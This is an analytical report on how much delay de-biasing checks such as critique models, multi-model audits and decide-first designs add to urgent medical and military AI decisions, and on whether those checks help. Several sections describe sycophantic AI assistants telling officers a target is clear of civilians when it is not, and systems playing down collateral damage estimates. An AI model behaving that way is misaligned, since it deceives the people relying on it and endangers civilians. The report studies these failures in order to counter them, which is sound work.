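# The speed cost of de-biasing safeguards in time-critical AI decision support

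## What the safeguards are and where the delay comes from

A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Examples include a hospital program that warns a doctor about a drug interaction and a military system that ranks targets for a commander. Some of these systems now use large language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. Designers can therefore add a de-biasing safeguard, or check, which is any step that stops the system's or the user's bias from shaping the decision. A second model might criticise the advice, or the screen might show the evidence against it. Every such step takes time to run and to read. A doctor choosing a long-term treatment has time for this, but one treating a patient in cardiac arrest may not.

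In medicine, "decision support" covers everything from allergy alerts to diagnostic aids. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo to the Pentagon by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, defines the military version as tools that turn large volumes of data into recommendations for decision-makers across the chain of command. A person still authorises the use of force, but the software has already selected which options that person sees. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this influence has escaped scrutiny because a human formally remains in charge.

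A decision is time-critical when its value falls noticeably within seconds or minutes of delay. US medical regulation uses a similar idea. Some clinical software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the health professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from this exemption because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. For example, software that predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements, and so guides an immediate escalation of care, is still regulated as a device. The FDA doesn't specify a threshold in seconds or minutes, which the law firm Covington lists as an open question in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical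 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

A single figure for the delay would hardly fit every case, because some decisions allow much less time than others. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, a system has already drafted strike orders and a commander has 60 seconds to authorise them. A 45-second check would go unnoticed on a ward round, but it would leave this commander only 15 seconds to decide.

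### The biases

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It leads to errors of commission, such as a doctor prescribing the dose on the screen although the patient's chart shows failing kidneys, and errors of omission, such as a nurse overlooking a deteriorating patient because no alarm sounded. Researchers also use the term overreliance for following wrong AI advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The FDA holds that urgency makes automation bias worse because the user has no time to weigh other information, though experimental results on that point conflict.

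Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first figure or answer seen. A pathologist who would have put the share of tumour cells in a sample at 40% sees the software's 60% and settles on 50%. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common way to put a number on this, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

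The pathologist's weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the software, and 1 that she adopted its figure. If the advice is well meant and independent of her own estimate, moving about halfway is generally rational, so a weight above 0 does not by itself prove a bias. It becomes a problem when she moves just as far towards a figure she could have recognised as poor. The formula also needs an initial estimate, so it cannot be used when the user sees the software's answer first and never makes one.

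Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for and favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) illustrates it with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and must find the rule behind them. Someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" typically tries 8-10-12, learns that it fits, and grows more confident. The real rule is "increasing numbers", so trying 1-2-3 would have shown that the guess was too narrow.

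Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, often at the expense of the truth. Jonathan Kwik, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute, gives a military example in *AI in the battlefield*, an interview with van Turennout (2025). An officer hopes to hear that a target is clear of civilians, and the assistant reports that it is, although a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

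Batista and Griffiths explain why such agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a user forms a hypothesis h\* from some early data d₀ and mentions it to the model. An unbiased source would ignore h\* and return new data d₁ from the process that really governs the matter, and over many rounds the user's beliefs would close in on the truth. A sycophantic model instead returns the sort of data one would expect if h\* were true. The user, unaware of this, updates by Bayes' rule in the ordinary way:

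p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Even a user with no confirmation bias becomes more confident in h\* with each reply, though none of the replies contains new information about the world. This argument assumes that the user takes the replies at face value, but people may discount flattery they expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, for example, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that a sycophantic chatbot still drew the choices of opposite-leaning users closer together.

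### Why militaries might want checks at the moment of use

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) argues for dealing with sycophancy in AI assistants at several stages. Kwik argues that sycophancy worsens officers' existing biases in the short term and leads the whole organisation to trust the system too much in the long term. The Asser Institute's 2025 summary of the paper attributes the behaviour to training, because models learn from human language, which tends to be affirming, and the people who rate their answers prefer those that match their own beliefs.

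Two remedies follow from that diagnosis. Developers can train a model on exchanges in which someone challenges a false assumption, and penalise it for agreeing with false claims. Armed forces can teach officers to recognise the problem and avoid phrasings known to trigger it. For example, asking "how many people are in the building?" gives the model less to agree with than asking it to confirm that the building is empty.

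Kwik does not expect these measures to suffice. He thinks design alone can never deal with sycophancy completely, so he also considers tools and procedures for when it appears despite earlier precautions. Critique models, counter-evidence sections and multi-model audits fit naturally among these. Developers can train a model for months, and an army can train an officer for weeks, without delaying any decision. These checks, however, happen at the moment of use and take up some of the minutes the officer has to decide.

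Kwik's argument is theoretical. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that a system might play down collateral damage estimates when accurate ones would complicate a mission. They are similarly careful, saying that researchers have observed such failures in experiments and that the failures could plausibly carry over to operations. That seems enough to justify looking for safeguards, but it gives little indication of how often a given safeguard would be worth the delay.

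### The safeguards

A critique model looks for faults in another model's advice before or while the user sees it. It is mainly meant to counter automation bias, by doing some of the checking that the user may skip. It can also catch sycophancy, though presumably less well if it reads the same leading question as the first model. One released example is the Critique feature in Researcher, Microsoft's AI tool for writing research reports (*Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model*, Constellation Research, March 2026). According to Microsoft, an OpenAI GPT model generates the report, and Anthropic's Claude reviews and improves it before delivery. Microsoft offers the feature to improve structure, completeness and sourcing, in work where a delay of a few minutes rarely matters.

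A medical system comes closer to actual de-biasing. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a panel of five doctors. One of them, "Dr. Challenger", acts as devil's advocate by looking for anchoring, pointing out contradictory evidence and proposing tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. Because the same model plays every doctor, Dr. Challenger may share the blind spots of the doctor it challenges. Nori and colleagues scored the system on accuracy and on the dollar cost of tests and visits, but not on the time the panel spent debating.

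A counter-evidence section presents the evidence against the system's recommendation. Designers use it mainly to counter confirmation bias, because it shows users evidence they would not have looked for, but it may also reduce anchoring. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposed a more radical version called "evaluative AI", in which the user picks a hypothesis and asks the system for evidence for and against it. The system need not make a recommendation.

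Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), by the retired US Army officers Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, calls for a similar safeguard, an AI "Chief Skeptic". It would use the CIA analyst Richards Heuer's method of listing several competing explanations and testing every piece of evidence against each of them. Woolley and McConnell believe it would have dismantled the case for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction by making policymakers consider the possibility that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. This is confident hindsight, and it assumes that the policymakers would have read the output. But Srivatsan (2026), a retired commander writing in the journal of the United Service Institution of India, argues that although AI systems can routinely generate contrary scenarios, staffs that organise information for efficiency put them in annexes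 that the decision-maker never sees.

A multi-model audit compares answers from several models, by vote, debate or a judging model. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) justifies this design by citing automation bias, in which fluent explanations make advice seem more credible than it is and users then amplify the model's lack of caution. When the models visibly disagree, the user can see that the first answer is open to question. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models with similar training can make the same mistake and sycophantic models can all give the answer the user hopes for.

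Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they accept advice, for example by requiring a doctor to enter a diagnosis before the software shows its own. They are a remedy for automation bias. Designs that have the user decide first are also a remedy for anchoring, because the doctor already has an initial estimate to defend. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several cognitive forcing designs against overreliance, with some success. These designs do not require a second model, so the delay may come entirely from the user's thinking.

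### From request to action

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a targeting case that helps show where the delay comes from. Analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a list with confidence levels and collateral damage estimates. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move, and asks for new options that use only the aircraft and weapons already on station. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, so the authorising commander and a military lawyer must weigh the greater risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

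Now suppose the unit has added a critique model, which flags the civilian estimate because it relies on images taken before people in the area began to flee. The resulting delay has four parts.

The first source of delay is running the models. The critique model has to process the plan and write its objection, and an audit that waits for every model's answer takes as long as the slowest one.

Someone then has to read the result, and how long that takes depends heavily on the format. Microsoft's Critique produces one improved report, so the user has little extra to read but may never learn what the reviewing model flagged. Microsoft says that Model Council, a sister feature, keeps each model's full report and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. That shows the user much more but takes longer to read. The FDA advises software makers to put the most decision-relevant information first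 and make further detail available to those who want it.

The analyst also needs time to reconsider, which means deciding how much weight to give the objection. She may look at the images again or ask the system for another plan. If she asks for another plan, the critique model has to run on that plan too, and the cycle repeats.

The last source of delay is consulting someone else. The analyst may not have the authority to dismiss an objection about civilians, so she calls the lawyer. The commander and the lawyer would have reviewed this strike anyway, so only the additional conversation counts as delay caused by the check. Its length depends on who is free to answer the phone, which software engineers can't control.

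The delay from a check is how much later the person acts with it than without it. Timing these parts separately and adding them up can overstate the delay, because some of the work can happen at the same time. The figures in this example are invented. Without a check, the analyst reads the plan in 10 seconds and acts. With one, the critique model runs for 8 seconds, its objection takes 5 seconds to read and 10 to think over, and the call to the lawyer lasts 60. If the steps overlap, the analyst reads the plan while the critique model runs, then thinks the objection over during the call.

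| Seconds after the plan is ready | One step at a time | With overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst starts reading the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Analyst finishes reading the plan | 18 | 10 |
| Analyst finishes reading the objection | 23 | 15 |
| Analyst finishes reconsidering | 33 | 25 |
| Call ends and analyst acts | 93 | 75 |
| Delay compared with no check | 83 | 65 |

If the critique model finds nothing wrong and the analyst takes 2 seconds to read the one-line result, the check adds 10 seconds in the first arrangement and 2 in the second. The check can also run during preparations for the action. If an aircraft needs four minutes to get into position and the unit can still call off the action, even the slower arrangement doesn't delay it.

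However, an analyst who reads the plan while the critique model is still running may settle on the machine's answer before the objection arrives. Holding the plan back until she can see both together would reduce this anchoring effect but bring back the 8-second delay.

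## Measuring the delay that critique models and multi-model audits add

The targeting example used an invented figure, 8 seconds, for the time a critique model takes to run. A realistic estimate starts with a single call to a model. Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The model first reads the prompt, then writes its answer one token after another, so:

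time for one call = time to first token + (output tokens / tokens per second)

Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed of commercial models, lists one that starts answering after 10.82 seconds and writes 60 tokens per second. The formula gives 10.82 + 500/60, or about 19.2 seconds, for a 500-token answer, which matches the company's figure for the whole response.

It's easy to put the wrong numbers into this formula. Many current models reason before they answer, writing thousands of tokens that the user may never see. For these models, the first term has to be the time to the first token of the answer, which includes the reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines "output speed" as output tokens divided by the total time of the request, including the initial wait, so adding the wait to a time based on that speed counts it twice.

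When one call needs the result of another, their times add up. When calls can run side by side, the group takes as long as its slowest member. An audit in which three models answer in parallel and a fourth call compares their answers therefore takes:

time for the audit = max(t₁, t₂, t₃) + t(judge)

A debate is slower because it takes several such steps in a row, and a model can't respond to another's answer until that answer is finished.

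### Estimates for models from autumn 2026

Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes a critique of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, and a counter-evidence section of 400 tokens. In the audit, Astra and two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, each write 100 tokens in parallel, and Astra then writes another 100 comparing the answers.

All three models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Artificial Analysis measured Astra's wait before the first answer token at each setting, and its *Anthropic* has the same measurements for the Claude models. The estimates assume a writing speed of 54 tokens per second, which Artificial Analysis lists for Astra. Claude Fable 5.1, a slightly older model, reached 69 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis tests. At that speed, a 100-token answer would finish less than half a second sooner.

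| Effort setting | Short critique | Counter-evidence section | Three-model audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 s | 10 s | 14 s |
| Medium | 8 s | 13 s | 23 s |
| High | 39 s | 44 s | 77 s |
| Extra high | 98 s | 104 s | 197 s |
| Maximum | 202 s | 208 s | 538 s |

The effort setting affects the delay far more than the length of the text does. In every row, writing the short critique takes just under 2 seconds, and the rest of the delay is the wait before writing starts. A commander with 60 seconds to authorise a strike would have 52 seconds left after a critique at medium effort and 21 seconds after one at high effort. At extra high effort, the critique would arrive too late.

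More reasoning improves the models, but with sharply diminishing returns. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine difficult tests, Astra scores 43 at low effort, 52 at medium and 57 at maximum. Moving from low to medium adds about 3 seconds of waiting, while moving from medium to maximum adds more than three minutes. Most of the tests are long tasks such as coding, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model finds the flaw in a treatment plan. Still, medium effort looks like a sensible starting point for a check that has to finish within a minute.

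A designer could also choose a smaller model, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which starts answering in about one second with its reasoning switched off. But even with reasoning on, it scores only 7 on the index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. A critic that weak may miss real faults or object to sound advice.

Faster hardware avoids that compromise. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announces a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the standard speed. Models also reason by generating tokens, so such hardware shortens both the wait before an answer and the time taken to write it. At its measured speed, Astra would generate roughly 10,800 tokens during its 200-second wait. At 750 tokens per second, that would take about 14 seconds. The 750 figure is a maximum reported by OpenAI for a different model, but even half that gain would bring the times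 in the bottom rows of the table within the limits of many urgent decisions.

The prompt adds time of its own. A critique model has to read the plan and at least some of the evidence behind it. The research group Epoch AI measured this by switching reasoning off, sending prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens and asking for a one-word reply. It then fitted a curve for each model:

seconds to first token = α + βx + γx²

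where x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. The squared term reflects a common design in which the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the work grows faster than the text. For GPT-6 Astra, α is 1.48, β is 20.48 and γ is 11.63. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, or around 150 pages, takes 3.6 seconds by this formula, and one of 500,000 tokens takes 14.6. Claude Sonnet 5 has almost no squared term and needs about 1.8 and 7 seconds. Giving the critique model a whole intelligence file instead of the relevant pages could therefore more than double the delay of a quick check.

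### The slowest calls

These are typical times, and someone with a deadline also needs to know how bad the slow cases are. Suppose that an audit uses five models in parallel, and that each of them exceeds the time limit on 5% of requests. If the slow requests are independent of each other, the chance that all five models answer in time is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The other 23% of audits are late:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

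To bring late audits back down to 5%, each model could be slow on only about 1% of its requests.

Typical audits are slower too. If five models have the same spread of response times, half of all audits take longer than 87% of single calls. With three models, the figure is 79%. The audit column in the table above does not account for this, so its figures are somewhat too low.

The 23% figure assumes that the models are slow independently of one another, which is doubtful. Epoch AI suspects that much of the variation it saw came from queueing and routing at the provider, and models that share a provider or a network link will often be slow together. The share of late audits would be 5% if slow requests always coincided and 25% if they never did, so 23% is close to the worst case. When all of a unit's models are slow at once, it can't get a quick answer from any of them, which is a separate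 problem from the delay the audit adds.

Some requests fail outright. At extra-high effort, Artificial Analysis recorded failures on 3.2% of requests to Opus 5.5 and none for Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis' *Google* lists 5.5% for Gemini 4 Neon. An audit of these three models would lack at least one answer 8.5% of the time, again assuming that failures are independent. Retrying Gemini would add about a minute. The alternative is to go ahead with two answers, and it's better to settle that rule before an emergency.

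### What the extra time buys

Accuracy usually improves when models produce several answers to a question. Debate between the models is the slow step, and it is much less clear that the improvement depends on it.

Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, measured the time and benefit of a debate between two copies of a model. Each copy looked at a product's picture and title and chose from a list of options an attribute that the text didn't state, such as the shape of a piece of jewellery. Each then read the other's answer and reasoning and chose again. Huang and Caragea tested six models on 1,610 products. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy figures.

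| Model | Accuracy before debate | Time before → after | Gain in points | Points per extra second | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 44.0% | 3.3 → 6.8 s | 4.61 | 1.30 | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 71.4% | 2.3 → 6.1 s | 4.47 | 1.19 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 3.7 → 8.0 s | 1.74 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 75.6% | 4.3 → 9.0 s | 1.38 | 0.30 | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.2% | 7.2 → 12.8 s | 0.99 | 0.18 | 4% |
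| GPT-o1 | 86.3% | 8.7 → 19.2 s | 1.25 | 0.12 | 9% |

The exchange multiplied the time by 1.78 to 2.62 and raised accuracy by 0.99 to 4.61 points. GPT-o1, the most accurate model, gained the least accuracy per second. Huang and Caragea conclude that debate suits weak models better when time is short, but weak models gain more points per second partly because they have more errors to fix. The exchange removed 9% of GPT-o1's errors and only 8% of Phi's. GPT-o1 comes last mainly because it is slow, which is a reason to look for a faster strong model rather than to prefer a weak one.

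Huang and Caragea also compared debate with a simple vote. They asked GPT-4o each question ten times and took the most common answer, which gave 86.69% accuracy. They report 87.91% for a debate with the same number of calls, using two copies over five rounds, but elsewhere in the paper the same setup scores 86.83%. The higher figure matches the result of picking the best round for each of the five product categories, which nobody running a live system could identify in advance. With the lower figure, debate beats voting by only 0.14 points.

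A larger comparison, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), found no overall advantage for debate over majority voting. It tested 23 small models from eleven vendors on arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and short biographies. In the main debate, three copies of a model each answered in three rounds, giving nine answers in total. The voting method took the majority of nine independent answers from the same model. Averaged over the four tasks with automatic scoring, accuracy was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for voting. Voting was clearly better on the common-sense questions, by 2.3 points, and the two methods roughly tied on the other three tasks.

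On a workstation with two graphics cards, a batch of 100 problems took 5 minutes with single answers, 12 with voting and 20 with debate. The machine processes the problems together, so dividing these times by 100 doesn't give the wait for one question. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, because the models reread a growing transcript in every round.

For a single urgent question, the relative gap between voting and debate is probably wider than on the workstation, where debate took 1.6 times as long. A commercial service can run nine independent answers in parallel, but three rounds of debate have to run in order. With 100-token answers from Astra at medium effort, a vote would take about 8 seconds and a debate about 23, or about three times as long, without allowing for slow calls.

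Anyone who uses debate should probably stop after one exchange. Ferreira and colleagues found that ten teams of mixed models averaged 84.6% accuracy before any exchange and 87.2% after one, with almost no change over three more. In Huang and Caragea's tests, GPT-4o did slightly worse after four exchanges than after one, and from the second exchange on it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

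#### One model with the same budget

The extra tokens might do more good if the first model used them for its own reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require several facts in a chain. They set the same limit on reasoning tokens for a single model and for a team of copies of it. One team had a Skeptic, which looked for pitfalls and alternative interpretations, alongside two solvers and a fact extractor.

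With 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single model scored an average of 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 38.8% for debate and 38.1% for the team with the Skeptic. At 10,000 tokens the three scored nearly the same, at 42.6%, 42.0% and 42.3%. The teams scored well above the single model only at 100 tokens, a budget at which Tran and Kiela think neither arrangement produces useful reasoning. Most of that lead came from Google's Gemini models, whose real token use is hard to verify.

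A team can use the same number of tokens as a single model in less time, because its members can work in parallel. Comparing them at equal tokens could therefore be unfair to teams when time is limited. But even a debate with 2,000 tokens averaged 40.3%, below the single model with 1,000.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model has in front of it, and M the messages that members of a team pass on. The messages come from C, so they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

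I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality assumes an ideal reader who makes perfect use of C. A real model may overlook part of C, and a critic is meant to catch that kind of mistake. Tran and Kiela accept this limit, and they damaged the text that one of the models read to find the point at which teams match a single model. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, a team working in sequence beat the single model. When they added irrelevant sentences, the single model still did better. A second reader may therefore be more useful for garbled reports than for merely long ones, although this evidence comes from one model and one set of questions.

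#### A skeptic instead of a second solver

Most of these experiments count right answers, whereas a critique model is supposed to raise doubts. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) comes closer to that purpose with VerifyAgent, a system that checks research hypotheses against published papers. An Advocate looks for support, a Skeptic looks for caveats and contrary results, and an Arbitrator decides whether each claim is supported, contested, refuted or unknown. One model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, plays all three roles.

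Across 40 hypotheses, VerifyAgent marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for a debate in which both sides had the same instructions. This suggests that telling one side to disagree brings out more disagreement. But a single critic working alone marked 20.1% in one pass, so most of the increase didn't require a debate. There was no answer key to show whether the additional contested claims were wrong. Some may have been sound, and a needless objection adds delay in an emergency.

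VerifyAgent made an average of 8.3 model calls per hypothesis. If the calls ran one after another and each took 5 seconds, like the low-effort critique above, the check would take about 41 seconds. For a decision due within one minute, I would want far more than two extra percentage points of contested claims before choosing VerifyAgent over a single critic.

### Errors that models share

An audit can't expose an error that every model makes, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look safer.

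A small calculation shows why adding models stops helping. Suppose that 30% of the first model's errors are common to all models, and that on the remaining 70% each additional model has a 20% chance of giving the same wrong answer. With k models in total, the share of errors that nobody contradicts is:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2^(k−1)

These percentages are invented. The right-hand column uses the same 5% chance of a slow answer as before.

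| Models in the audit | Errors that no model contradicts | Audits with at least one slow answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 30% | 23% |

Going from three models to five catches hardly any more errors but makes late audits much more common. This result depends heavily on the 30% figure, and the available experiments give only indirect evidence about the real value.

Errors clustered strongly in Tran and Kiela's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single model got 786 of 1,175 questions wrong, and a team of copies working in sequence also failed on 714 of those, or 91%. The team's error rate over all the questions was 71%. Part of the overlap reflects hard questions. Tran and Kiela note that when both the single model and the team failed, they tended to pursue different wrong answers. An audit could have flagged many of these cases, but the user would have had no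 correct answer to switch to.

Different models seem to share fewer errors than copies of one model. In the debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. But discussion did not raise the average score of the 80 main mixed teams, which was 88.4% when they debated and 89.4% when the same models just voted.

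Agreement among the models that judged the biographies suggests choosing audit models from different companies over different sizes from one company. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two OpenAI judges, one six times the size of the other, agreed at about 0.76, while judges from different companies reached only 0.32 to 0.57. These scores don't measure shared errors directly, because they include cases where both judges were right. By this standard, the audit estimated earlier is poorly designed because it uses two Claude models. Replacing Opus 5.5 with Gemini 4 Neon at extra-high effort would add variety without adding time, because Astra is the slowest of the group either way.

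### From benchmarks to operational advice

The delay from sequential and parallel calls can be calculated the same way for any system, but the measured times are less likely to carry over. A hospital or an army may run its own models on its own hardware, over a slower or busier network than the one Artificial Analysis used, and its prompts may be much longer than a question about jewellery.

The accuracy gains are even harder to generalize to treatment plans. Nearly all the tasks had short answers that a computer could compare, so counting votes takes almost no time. Three treatment plans may agree in substance but use different wording, or they may differ in one dose that matters. Someone has to judge whether the plans agree before the votes can be counted, which removes part of voting's speed advantage over debate.

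These results may also not hold for the best current models. Huang and Caragea used models that are now far behind the best, and Ferreira and colleagues chose small ones because the strongest models have little room to improve on these tests. Among their main three-model teams, debate significantly beat voting only where all three models were strong, and then by 0.44 points. Tran and Kiela found that a single model kept up with a sequential team across several generations of Gemini. This is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to old models, but the finding covers only one model family and one type of question.

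More importantly, none of these experiments tested the kind of bias that can arise when an officer hints at the answer he wants or a doctor has already settled on a diagnosis. A critic that adds one point of accuracy on product attributes might do much more to correct a sycophantic answer, or it might also agree with the officer. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence of which arrangements waste time than of how much protection a check provides.

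Ferreira and colleagues found a practical problem that probably does carry over. Long debates could exceed a model's configured text limit, after which it returned an empty answer without warning. On a set of difficult science questions, one model's debates scored 24% with a small limit and 82% with a larger one. A benchmark counts an empty answer as wrong, but a commander could easily mistake an empty critique for one that found no problems, so the display needs to distinguish a check that found nothing from one that never finished.

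## Measuring how long people take to use a check and whether it helps them

Researchers have to measure how long people take to read an objection and think it over, because no formula gives that time. They have one group do a task with the check and another do the same task without it, then compare the two. A useful experiment measures how much longer people take with the check, how often they follow bad advice, and how often they reach the right answer. People who follow bad advice less often don't necessarily get more answers right, because a check that makes them doubt the machine can also make them reject good advice.

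### Deciding before seeing the advice

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured all three with a form of cognitive forcing. In their main experiment, 316 people recruited online played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules for choosing a medicine. One rule might prescribe antibiotics for aching joints or jaundice. Other choices took two steps, with one rule for inferring low blood pressure from the visible symptoms and another for choosing a medicine based on it. Two medicines could be correct. The one that accounted for more of the symptoms scored 1, the other 0.5, and a wrong medicine 0.

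A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, always with a short reason. A participant who always followed it would have scored 0.70. Some participants saw this advice together with the question. Others had to choose a medicine before seeing the advice, and could then change their answer.

Some participants in each group worked with two timers on the screen, one for the whole 20-minute session and one counting down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The timers created pressure without a real deadline. When the 60 seconds ran out, the number turned red and went negative, but the participant could carry on.

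| Format | Time per alien, without → with timers | Overreliance, without → with timers | Score, without → with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 s | – | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| Advice shown first | 76 → 41 s | 0.41 → 0.59 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Participant decides first | 79 → 55 s | 0.36 → 0.44 | 0.79 → 0.76 |

Overreliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that matched the participant's final answer. This measure somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because a participant could also choose the second-best medicine without the AI.

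With the timers running, people took 14 seconds longer per alien when they decided first, and their overreliance fell from 0.59 to 0.44. Scores did not differ detectably between the two formats.

The delay depended heavily on the timers. Without them, deciding before seeing the advice took only 3 seconds longer. With them, people who saw the advice from the start nearly halved their time, while those who had to decide first sped up much less. Presumably the first group saved time by accepting the advice with little thought, which people who decide first can't do. A hospital that tested this check without time pressure might conclude that it added almost no time, and later find that it made each decision a third longer when staff were rushed.

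It may seem odd that a large fall in overreliance barely moved the score, but some arithmetic explains it. The AI failed to recommend the best medicine in 40% of cases, so a fall of 0.15 in overreliance changes the answer in only 6% of all cases. Suppose that half of those answers had been second-best and half wrong, and that every one of them became the best answer:

0.40 × 0.15 × (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.045

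These assumptions imply a gain of at most 0.045. The measured gain was 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, so the data are consistent with both the full gain and no gain. An experiment of this size can show that a check changes how people use advice, but it would have to be much larger to show that the check improves their decisions.

#### Habits formed under pressure

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 participants worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between timed and untimed. The result was less clear because people who had been through a timed block kept working in much the same way once the timers were gone. With the advice shown first, they averaged 48 seconds per alien in the untimed blocks, compared with 76 seconds for people in the later experiment who never saw a timer. Practice is unlikely to explain the difference, since both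 experiments lasted 20 minutes.

This matters for anyone testing a check, because if the same doctors use it first under time pressure and then without it, the first test will affect the results of the second. Each condition therefore needs its own group of people. The effect may also matter on the ward, where a doctor who comes from an emergency to a case that allows ten minutes might still skim the advice as if she had only one minute. However, Swaroop and colleagues observed the effect only within a single session, so they can't say whether it would last until the next day.

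#### Differences between people

Some participants consistently overrelied on the AI much more than others. A participant's overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted their overreliance in the last ten. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance poorly.

Swaroop and colleagues also looked at a group in which the format changed at random from alien to alien. On hard questions under time pressure, the half who overrelied most scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they decided first. The other half scored about the same in both formats, so the check slowed them down with little or no gain in accuracy. This suggests reserving the check for the people who need it, but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis of perhaps two dozen people in each half.

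Showing advice only some of the time may make people overrely on it when it appears. Without timers, members of the same group overrelied on up-front advice more than people who received it for every alien. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. It disappeared under time pressure, possibly because the timers had already increased overreliance.

### Time pressure and reliance on AI

The timers raised overreliance on up-front advice from 0.41 to 0.59, which fits the FDA's view that urgency makes automation bias worse. Results from experts support that view less strongly.

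Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

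Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, an increase that was statistically significant but small. The measure was a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. A pathologist who would have said 40% and sees an AI estimate of 60% would settle on 49.6% at a reliance of 0.48 and 50.8% at 0.54.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted clear cases of automation bias, based on the minimum of 25% tumour cells that laboratories need for direct DNA sequencing. A case counted if an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25% and the expert moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown.

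The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4 without it. But individual errors varied so widely that the difference has a standard error of around 6 points and could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues report the figures descriptively and did not test the difference statistically.

Greater reliance also did not make the experts worse on average. The AI reduced their mean error by 1.8 points without the countdown and by 3.1 points with it, although this difference could also be due to chance. A check that simply discouraged these pathologists from relying on the AI under time pressure might have done harm.

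#### Why the experiments disagree

Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting earlier findings on time pressure. People depended more on automation when time was short in work by Rice and colleagues from 2008, but less in work by Rieger and Manzey from 2022. Rosbach and colleagues conclude only that the effect may vary with the task or setting.

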